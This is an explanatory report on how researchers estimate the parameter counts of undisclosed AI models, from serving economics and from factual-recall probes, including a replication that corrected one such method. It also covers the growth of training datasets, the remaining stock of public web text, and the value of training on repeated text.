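Erdil forecast with 80% confidence that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025, and his forecast is now partly testable.

The evidence on this forecast is mixed. If Musk's remark is accurate, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters, well above GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may also have been larger than GPT-4. ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters* suggests that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, but gives no source. Kimi K2, with just over one trillion, was smaller than GPT-4.

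GPT-5 is the most important case, but its size is unknown. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less compute to pretrain than GPT-4.5. By contrast, each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. The estimate is a reason to doubt that GPT-5 was unusually large, but it isn't proof, because a sparse model can have many parameters and use little compute. Claude 4's size is also unknown, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecast came true.

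Erdil's forecast looks more accurate with a later deadline. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max both exceed 1.8 trillion parameters, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 do not. But the two larger models came out in 2026, at least a year later than Erdil expected.

His 60% forecast of less than tenfold growth over the following three years runs until 2028 if counted from the first half of 2025, so the result is still open. Growth so far is consistent with the forecast. If the next generation began with Grok 3, at about 3 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would mean 30 trillion, three times the size of the largest model any developer has announced.

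The margin is narrower for open-weight models. Tenfold growth from Kimi K2 would mean 10.4 trillion parameters by July 2028. Kimi K3 was 2.7 times as large as K2 after one year, and at that rate Kimi models would reach about 20 trillion parameters after two more years. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and the largest of these would be just below the 10.4 trillion threshold.

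Erdil also explained why he expected growth to be limited. He estimated that existing hardware could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens and only 10 to 20 tokens a second. He thought that, at that price, most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spends more time reasoning. The sizes Musk and Alibaba have announced all fall within this range.

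## How the size of undisclosed models is estimated

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so the figures at the top of the growth trend are outsiders' estimates. Even the usual figure for GPT-4 is unconfirmed, and The Decoder writes only that the model "reportedly" contained 1.8 trillion parameters. Outside researchers cannot see the weights of such models, so they have tried to estimate the parameter count from a model's price and speed, or from how many facts it knows.

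### How price and speed limit a model's size

To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory and then do arithmetic with them. For a dense model with N parameters, the time per token cannot be shorter than either of these:

- reading time = p × N / B
- arithmetic time = 2 × N × b / C

Here p is the number of bytes that store one parameter, B is the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chips can read each second), b is the number of users the chips serve at once, and C is the number of operations the chips can do each second.

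According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can in theory read 64 terabytes a second. If each user receives 100 tokens a second, the server has a hundredth of a second for each token and can read at most 640 gigabytes in that time. If each parameter takes one byte, the model can have no more than 640 billion parameters. The practical limit is lower because the server also has to read the stored conversation and pass data between chips.

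Price also limits estimates of a model's size. Chips read the weights once for all the users being served together, so a provider can lower its cost per token by serving more users at once. But a larger group requires more arithmetic and more stored conversation data, which slows each user's output. On given hardware, a model that is both fast and cheap is therefore probably small.

A provider can also spread a large model over more chips to recover some of the speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that the time per token grows with only the square root of model size and falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Estimating size from speed therefore means squaring the speed ratio, which also squares any error in it. If one model generates text twice as fast as another on the same hardware, the rule implies that it has a quarter of the parameters.

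### The estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o

In late 2024, Erdil compared the prices and speeds of OpenAI's models for short requests:

| Model | Output speed per user (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |

GPT-4o was probably much smaller than the original GPT-4, because it was much faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, which was itself cheaper than GPT-4.

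Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how fast an operator could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at each price. Erdil assumed that each chip costs $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, a chip has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 a second, to cover its cost. If OpenAI charges twice its chip costs, the required speed rises to about 167 tokens a second.

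Serving GPT-4o comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second per user, with some profit, seemed to require a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. Erdil added that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two, which would put the true size between 100 and 400 billion.

The square-root rule gives a rough check on Erdil's estimate. GPT-4o generated text 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so if both ran on the same hardware, it would have between a third and a seventh of Turbo's parameters. Turbo's size is unknown, but if it was as large as GPT-4, GPT-4o would have about 240 to 540 billion parameters. If Turbo was smaller, the result would be closer to Erdil's.

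Erdil's reasoning about Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million tokens, and a very well optimised system might have run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. Erdil assumed that Anthropic made a substantial profit, which implied that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. He also noted that Sonnet barely slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context, and estimated that it had 400 billion parameters.

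### What can distort these estimates

The largest unknown is the profit margin. If a developer is not losing money, a token costs it at most the price it charges. But the developer may charge several times its costs, or accept a loss to win customers.

The estimate also depends on the precision of the weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chips have to read, which doubles the limit in the B200 example to 1.28 trillion parameters. Some providers use a small model to draft several tokens and have the large model check them together. One reading of the large model's weights can then yield several tokens, so the model looks smaller than it is.

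Outsiders also can't see how a provider batches requests. A provider can run the same model quickly for a few users at a high price or slowly for many users at a low price, so one published price and speed reflect only one of its options. Newer hardware has a smaller effect. By the cube-root rule, doubling the memory bandwidth makes a model 26% faster, and an analyst unaware of the change would underestimate the model's size by a factor of about 1.6.

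Sparsity makes it harder to know whether the method estimates active or total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model's speed reflects its active parameters when it serves one user, but when it serves hundreds of users together, their tokens go to nearly all the experts, and the server has to read most of the model at every step. Erdil's calculation estimated the size of GPT-4o by scaling down GPT-4, so any mistake in the reported design of GPT-4 carries over to the estimate.

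Developers also design attention differently. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how response time grows with input length. The part that grows with the square of the length was much larger for OpenAI's GPT models than for Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus. The tests covered models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they suggest that attention design can keep speed steady on long inputs, so steady speed is weak evidence of a model's size.

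Some estimates also use memory capacity as a limit on model size. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for 1.1 trillion parameters at one byte each. This limit applies only if the developer keeps the whole model on one such server, and Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 chips.

### Counting the facts a model knows

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, proposed estimating a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, a method that does not depend on hardware or prices. A model cannot work out the year a small town was founded, so it has to store that fact, and each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. Published estimates of this limit range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter, too wide a range for a direct calculation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore measures how many such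 facts models of known size can recall, and uses the results to estimate the size of closed models.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401, 557 come from the public database Wikidata, 345 are about computer scientists, and Li added the other 97 by hand or from earlier versions. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, called landmarks. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one did not.

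| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The research field of Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The research field of Jeffrey Helt |
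| 7 | None | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. For questions about researchers, naming the right field without any supporting detail scored 0.5. The overall score, A, was the average of the seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

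A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the total parameter count in billions. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 15 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and raising 10 to that power gives an estimate of about 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.8 trillion. Li used unrounded numbers and reported 9.7 trillion.

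Because the score is in the exponent, small errors in it become large errors in the estimated size. If the score is off by 0.05, the exponent is off by 0.05 / 0.147 = 0.34, and the estimate changes by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2. A score of 0.669 would have given GPT-5.5 about 4.5 trillion parameters, and a score of 0.769 more than 21 trillion. The estimate was also an extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the line had a sixth as many parameters.

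### The replication and Li's reply

Two outside researchers soon re-ran the code and found that it replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the method in the paper. For example, a small model that gets 10% of a tier's questions right, gets 60% wrong and refuses the rest should score 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 for that tier, but the code gave it zero.

This floor mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more when they do not know an answer. Models with fewer than a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with more than 500 billion scored 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. This made the fitted line of score against model size too flat, so the same difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size, which inflated the size estimates for the best closed models.

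The researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these questions were about a computer scientist who shares a name with another, and one was about which country Cape Simpson is in, although Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica all have capes of that name.

After they removed the floor and the flawed questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 1.1 trillion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 to 0.68 trillion, which is closer but still too low by a factor of about 1.5. They said they were quite uncertain about GPT-5.5's true size, and took the sixfold drop in its estimate as evidence that the method's estimates are unreliable and too sensitive to methodological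 choices.

Li largely agreed. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them. Li wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that a range would have been more honest than a single number.

### The revised estimates

By July 2026, Li had rewritten the paper in response. The new version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. It also removes 89 flawed questions and fits the line to 93 open-weight models:

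A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

An error of 0.05 now changes the estimate by a factor of 2.1. Li also recalculated the results under other scoring rules:

| Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | GPT-5.5 (trillion parameters) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (trillion parameters) | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 4.7 | 7.3 | 3.2 times |
| −0.5 | Yes | 4.6 | 12.0 | 2.7 times |
| −0.5 | No | 2.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 times |
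| −1 | Yes | 4.9 | 18.0 | 2.7 times |
| −1 | No | 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 times |
| −2 | Yes | 4.4 | 34.5 | 3.0 times |
| −2 | No | 0.97 | 4.1 | 9.9 times |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the widest spread, partly because it was the landmark for the sixth tier and so scores unusually well there. Li therefore leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main list of estimates. For GPT-5.5, the rules used in April (−1 with a floor) now give 4.9 trillion parameters, about half the original figure. Removing the flawed questions changed the top estimates by less than 5%, so most of that drop probably came from other changes to the questions and the models.

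With no penalty, these are some of the estimates for recent closed models:

| Model | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

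The last row is almost certainly too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 often declines to answer when it is unsure, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. Refusals can lower an estimate greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. By the fitted line, that drop would mean a fall from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

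Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the size estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher with reasoning than without, which made its estimated size 12 times larger even though the weights were the same. This is an extreme case, and across 30 models reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points.

### What survived the replication

Li tested the relation between size and recall by leaving out each of the 93 open models in turn and predicting its size from a line fitted to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three of the true size. The worst prediction was 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, seven times its true size. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was predicted to have 18 billion.

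Total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised paper, the total count explains 67% of the variation in scores and the active count 41%. Facts therefore seem to be spread across all the experts, including those that a given token does not use. These percentages overstate the advantage, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relation harder to see. In the April data, predictions from active parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.69 and those from total parameters by 1.49.

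Newer models do not seem to remember more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month. A size scale based on obscure facts should therefore last longer than one based on reasoning tests, which would soon go out of date. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did better than the larger V3.2 on DeepSeek's own factual tests.

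### Comparing the estimates with other evidence

Developers have mentioned the sizes of a few closed models, which allows a rough test of the estimates. Elon Musk implied sizes for Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025, and later described Grok 4.2 as "just 0.5t", according to MindStudio.

| Model | Size from factual recall | Size given by the developer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.4 times too low |
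| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.5 times too low |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.69 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1.4 times too high |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.61 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.6 times too low |

All four estimates are within a factor of two, which is better than the stated range suggests. However, Grok 3 and Grok 4 share an underlying model, so they are hardly separate tests, and Musk's numbers are unconfirmed.

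The two methods give overlapping estimates for GPT-4o. Its score of 65.4% on the revised questions corresponds to 390 billion parameters, with a 90% range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil's range is 100 to 400 billion, and the central estimates differ by a factor of two. The gap is larger for GPT-4, whose score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the reported 1.8 trillion. Based on factual recall, GPT-4 is therefore only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, while Erdil's estimate makes it nine times as large. The reported figure for GPT-4 is still just inside the 90% range, which extends to 2.0 trillion.

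The method is least certain for the largest models. The 93 open models include only two sizes at or above 1 trillion parameters: about 1 trillion (Kimi K2.5 and K2.6) and 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The line is therefore poorly tested at the sizes of the leading closed models. Kimi K3 would be a good test because its 2.8 trillion parameters are public. If the line holds at that size, K3 should answer about 79% of the revised questions correctly.

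Published guesses can look more reliable than they are, because matching numbers may come from a single source. Thompson, who maintains a widely used table of model sizes, cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an independent check on his own figure for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil's estimate was for GPT-4o. Thompson also derives his first estimates of training data from the parameter counts, by assuming a number of tokens per parameter, so a wrong guess about size produces a wrong guess about data.

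This uncertainty is large enough to change the estimated growth trend. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion in April 2026, OpenAI's models grew by about 36% a year. At the low end of the range for GPT-5.5, they would have shrunk by 6% a year, and at the high end they would have doubled in size every year.

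## How training datasets grew, and how much text is left

The largest image datasets grew from about a million hand-labelled photographs in 2012 to 100 billion web images in 2025. The largest disclosed text datasets grew from millions of words in 2010 to more than 30 trillion tokens. Much of this text comes from public web pages, but the supply grows slowly, so researchers have tried to estimate when developers will run out. Developers who run short can train on the same text several times or generate new text with a model.

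### Images: from hand labels to scraped captions

AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Workers hired over the internet had checked the labels. One person spending five seconds on each photograph would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, to check them all once.

Google avoided this work with JFT-300M, an internal dataset of 300 million images that its researchers described in 2017. Software chose the labels from the text around each image and other clues on the web. About a fifth of the labels were wrong, but the dataset was more than 200 times as large as ImageNet.

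Models that learn from images and text together need images paired with captions instead of category labels. According to *Vision-Language Intelligence* (2022), early models relied on carefully matched pairs, which kept their datasets small. The largest widely used public dataset, Conceptual Captions, had about three million pairs. OpenAI's CLIP and DALL-E, both from 2021, were the first successful models to use hundreds of millions of pairs from the web.

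Many of these captions are alt text, the description that a website's author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. CLIP trains by matching a batch of images to their captions. The web page already pairs each image with its caption, so nobody has to label the images. Many captions are vague or wrong, but there are billions of them.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Source of labels or captions |
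|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (contest version) | 2012 | 1.28 million | People |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million | Software, from clues on the web |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | Web captions, strictly filtered |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 million | Web captions, with looser rules |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | Web captions |
| ALIGN's training set | 2021 | 1.8 billion | Web captions, with many errors |
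| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Web captions, filtered with CLIP |
| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Web captions and page titles, unfiltered |

The figure for ALIGN, a Google model, comes from the survey *Vision-Language Models for Vision Tasks* (2023), but Epoch AI lists 1.6 billion. According to the same survey, LAION-5B has 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no specific language. Checking all the LAION-5B pairs by hand at five seconds each would take one person about 4,000 working years.

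Between ImageNet and LAION-5B, the largest image datasets grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Growth since then depends on whether you count images before or after filtering. Google researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), without removing any for quality or language. This is 17 times the size of LAION-5B. They also used CLIP to select a high-quality subset of 5 billion pairs with English captions, which is only about twice the size of the English part of LAION-5B.

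### Text: from 6.4 million words to 36 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's list of language models begins in 2010 with a network from Johns Hopkins University that was trained on 6.4 million words, about as many as in 60 or 70 novels. The table shows some later entries, together with DeepSeek-V4.

| Model | Date | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| RNN LM | September 2010 | 6.4 million words |
| Word2Vec (large) | October 2013 | 33 billion words |
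| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1 billion words |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion words |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion words |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion tokens |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion tokens |
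| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion tokens |

Training datasets grew unevenly. Google's Word2Vec was trained on three times as many words in 2013 as GPT-2 was in 2019, because it was a very simple model that stored one list of numbers for each word and could process text with little computation. The figure for GPT-3 covers all the text that OpenAI collected, including text the model was not trained on. Epoch AI describes its unit as words, but its figures for most recent models match the developers' token counts, and this change of unit exaggerates the growth by about a third.

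Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, doubling every 6.4 months. Its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a lower factor of 2.7 for frontier language models, or a doubling every 8.4 months. Between the Johns Hopkins network and Qwen3, datasets grew by an average factor of 2.9 a year.

The rate of 3.7 may be higher partly because small academic datasets disappeared from the list. As they drop out, a line fitted through all the models rises faster than the largest datasets did. In May 2020, the list still included a model that was trained on 930,000 words, three weeks before GPT-3, which was trained on 370 billion. Every language model on the list from 2024 or later used more than a trillion words.

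All these rates are higher than the factor of 2.2 a year that the scaling law implies for frontier models since 2020. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in training compute of notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, and the law implies that datasets grow by the square root of that, 2.1, which is almost the same rate. Over five years, growth at 3.7 times a year multiplies a dataset by about 690, compared with 56 under the scaling law. Datasets grew faster than the law implies because developers first had to make up for the shortage of text used to train GPT-3 and its successors, and many then overtrained their models.

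### Whether text datasets have stopped growing

The largest disclosed datasets have not grown since April 2025. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens that month, and a year later *DeepSeek-V4* reported 33 trillion. If the record had grown 2.7 times a year, it would have reached 97 trillion tokens by then.

This is not enough to conclude that frontier datasets have levelled off, because one year is a short time and individual developers tend to expand their datasets in jumps. Alibaba went from 7 trillion to 36 trillion tokens between June 2024 and April 2025, and DeepSeek went from 15 trillion to 33 trillion in the 16 months before V4. The developers who publish their dataset sizes also use much less compute than the leaders. Training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the frontier level of 5 × 10²⁶. Under the rule of 20, a model trained at the frontier level should use 41 trillion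 tokens.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely say how much text they train their models on, and outside estimates vary widely. For GPT-4, Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion words, or about 6.5 trillion tokens. Other Epoch researchers applied the rule of 20 to GPT-4's estimated compute and got about 13 trillion tokens.

One entry in Epoch AI's list, for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released in August 2025, seems to contradict the plateau. It lists 150 trillion data points, four times the figure for Qwen3, but OpenAI has said only that the dataset contains trillions of tokens. Epoch AI may have estimated the number from training compute. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, and 6 × 5.1 billion × 150 trillion is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 4.9 × 10²⁴ in the same row.

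The 150 trillion figure is poor evidence of continued growth. This kind of calculation counts repeated text as new and treats compute used in later stages of training as if it had been used to process more text. The list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day and probably trained on similar text. Epoch AI also warns that some developers' statements, such as "trillions" of data points, fit a wide range of values.

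### The stock of public human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much usable text people have put on the public web. They rewrote the paper in 2024. In a summary of the new version, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They are 80% confident that a single training run will first use a dataset of that size between 2026 and 2032.

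They built up the estimate in four steps:

1. **Pages.** Google's search index holds about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. **Text per page.** An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion and the 95% range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
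3. **Quality.** Much web text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise of little use. From experiments with filtered datasets, they concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance.
4. **Repetition.** A model can go through the same text several times. They assumed that this makes a dataset worth three to five times its size.

The last two corrections nearly cancel out. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, 510 trillion tokens become about 410 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore already includes repetition, and corresponds to only about 75 trillion tokens of distinct text.

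As a check, the researchers estimated how much text internet users write each year and added it up over time. They treat the result, 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web including private messages and closed platforms, as an upper limit. Their low-end estimate is 130 trillion tokens, for Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Epoch AI's page on dataset growth gives a larger figure for the archive, hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

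The stock of text grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of between 0% and 10% a year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) use 3%, which would double the stock in 23 years. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the growth of web data as roughly linear and shortages as already acute in some areas, including medical and mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English.

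Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for training text by averaging two projections. One started from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and continued the past growth of datasets, which they measured at 2.4 times a year. The other applied the rule of 20 to projected compute, which gives 408 trillion tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They expected training runs to reach that level in 2028, their median estimate for when the stock of text would be fully used.

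### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The forecast has already changed once, because researchers learned to use more of the web. The 2022 version predicted that by 2024 developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, which it put at about 10 trillion tokens. According to Villalobos and colleagues, later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

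The 2024 version also included an extreme scenario in which developers overtrain their largest models by a factor of 100 and use up the text by 2025. No disclosed dataset came close to using it up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the effective stock, or nearly half of the 75 trillion different tokens if DeepSeek didn't repeat any text. Some of its text was probably synthetic, which would lower both shares.

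If datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year from V4-Pro's level in April 2026, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2028. At 3.7 a year, they will reach it around the start of 2028, and at the scaling law's 2.2, in early 2029. The date depends more on the size of the stock than on the growth rate. At 2.7 a year, datasets would reach 100 trillion tokens in mid-2027 but 1,000 trillion only in late 2029. All these dates are within the range of 2026 to 2032, but they depend on growth resuming after a year in which the largest disclosed dataset size did not rise.

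The compute-based projection now gives a slightly later date. Training compute has to grow a hundredfold from the current frontier of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 5 × 10²⁸. At fivefold growth per year, that takes almost three years, until about 2029.

Developers could use other human data, but each source has drawbacks. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using this data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Using it would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies control it. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

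Estimates conflict on how much images and video could add to the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or one second of video, as about 30 text tokens, which makes all the images on the web equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion. They concluded that this is not enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later wrote that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. Much of the difference comes from how many text tokens an image is counted as, and nobody has settled how much images improve a model's language skills.

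### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

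They then extended the Chinchilla law to repeated text by replacing the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes. R\* is a constant that describes how quickly repeated text loses its value. Its fitted value is about 15, so each pass is worth roughly a fifteenth less than the one before.

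For four passes over 1 trillion tokens, R is 3, and e^(−3/15) = e^(−0.2) = 0.819. The repeated text is therefore equivalent to 15 × (1 − 0.819) = 2.7 trillion new tokens. Adding the first pass gives 3.7 trillion, so the model learns as much from processing 4 trillion tokens as it would from 3.7 trillion different ones.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Equivalent in unique tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
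|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 trillion | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 trillion | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16 trillion | – |

More passes over the same data can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their formula badly underestimated the loss of models that got worse during training, such as those trained for 44 passes. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group had left most such runs out of the fit.

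In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on 1 to 16 passes over the same text. For each model size, they also measured how the loss falls with new text, and used this curve to estimate how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. Tokens in the second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as new tokens, about what the 2023 formula predicts.

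After that, the value fell faster than the formula allows. The average value of a repeated token dropped to one half after about this many passes:

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

Here repeated tokens count each time the model sees them. The result is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 or 11 at 300. With R\* = 15, the 2023 formula gives 25 passes for the same point. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text produced a worse model than the single pass did, an outcome the 2023 formula cannot represent.

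The new results still support the allowance for repetition in the estimate of the text stock. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, 5 passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over a dataset 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and 10 passes are equivalent to one pass over a dataset 5.5 times as large. These figures are close to the factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

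Larger models tolerate less repetition for a fixed amount of unique text. In another experiment by Chai and Xiong, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going through one portion of the data several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repeats over the whole run. Chai and Xiong's models were small and dense. Frontier models may tolerate less repetition, since the mixture-of-experts models that Jha and colleagues tested began to degrade at four passes.

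### Larger models on the same text

A developer with no new text to train on can also keep making the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining and estimate that it could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off.

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar limit. With 300 trillion training tokens, the limited data would still add about 0.011 to the loss of even an infinitely large model. A balanced model could reach the same total loss with about seven times as much text and eight times as many parameters as the compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens, which would take 56 times the compute. At the current growth rate, developers would have that much compute in two and a half years. During that time, parameters would have to grow much faster than data.

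The formula assumes that a larger model never does worse on the same text. Kim and colleagues tested this with very little text, giving their models only 200 million tokens but as much compute as the models could use. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each made its best number of passes over the text. The larger models were overfitting, meaning they learned details of the training text that do not help with other text.

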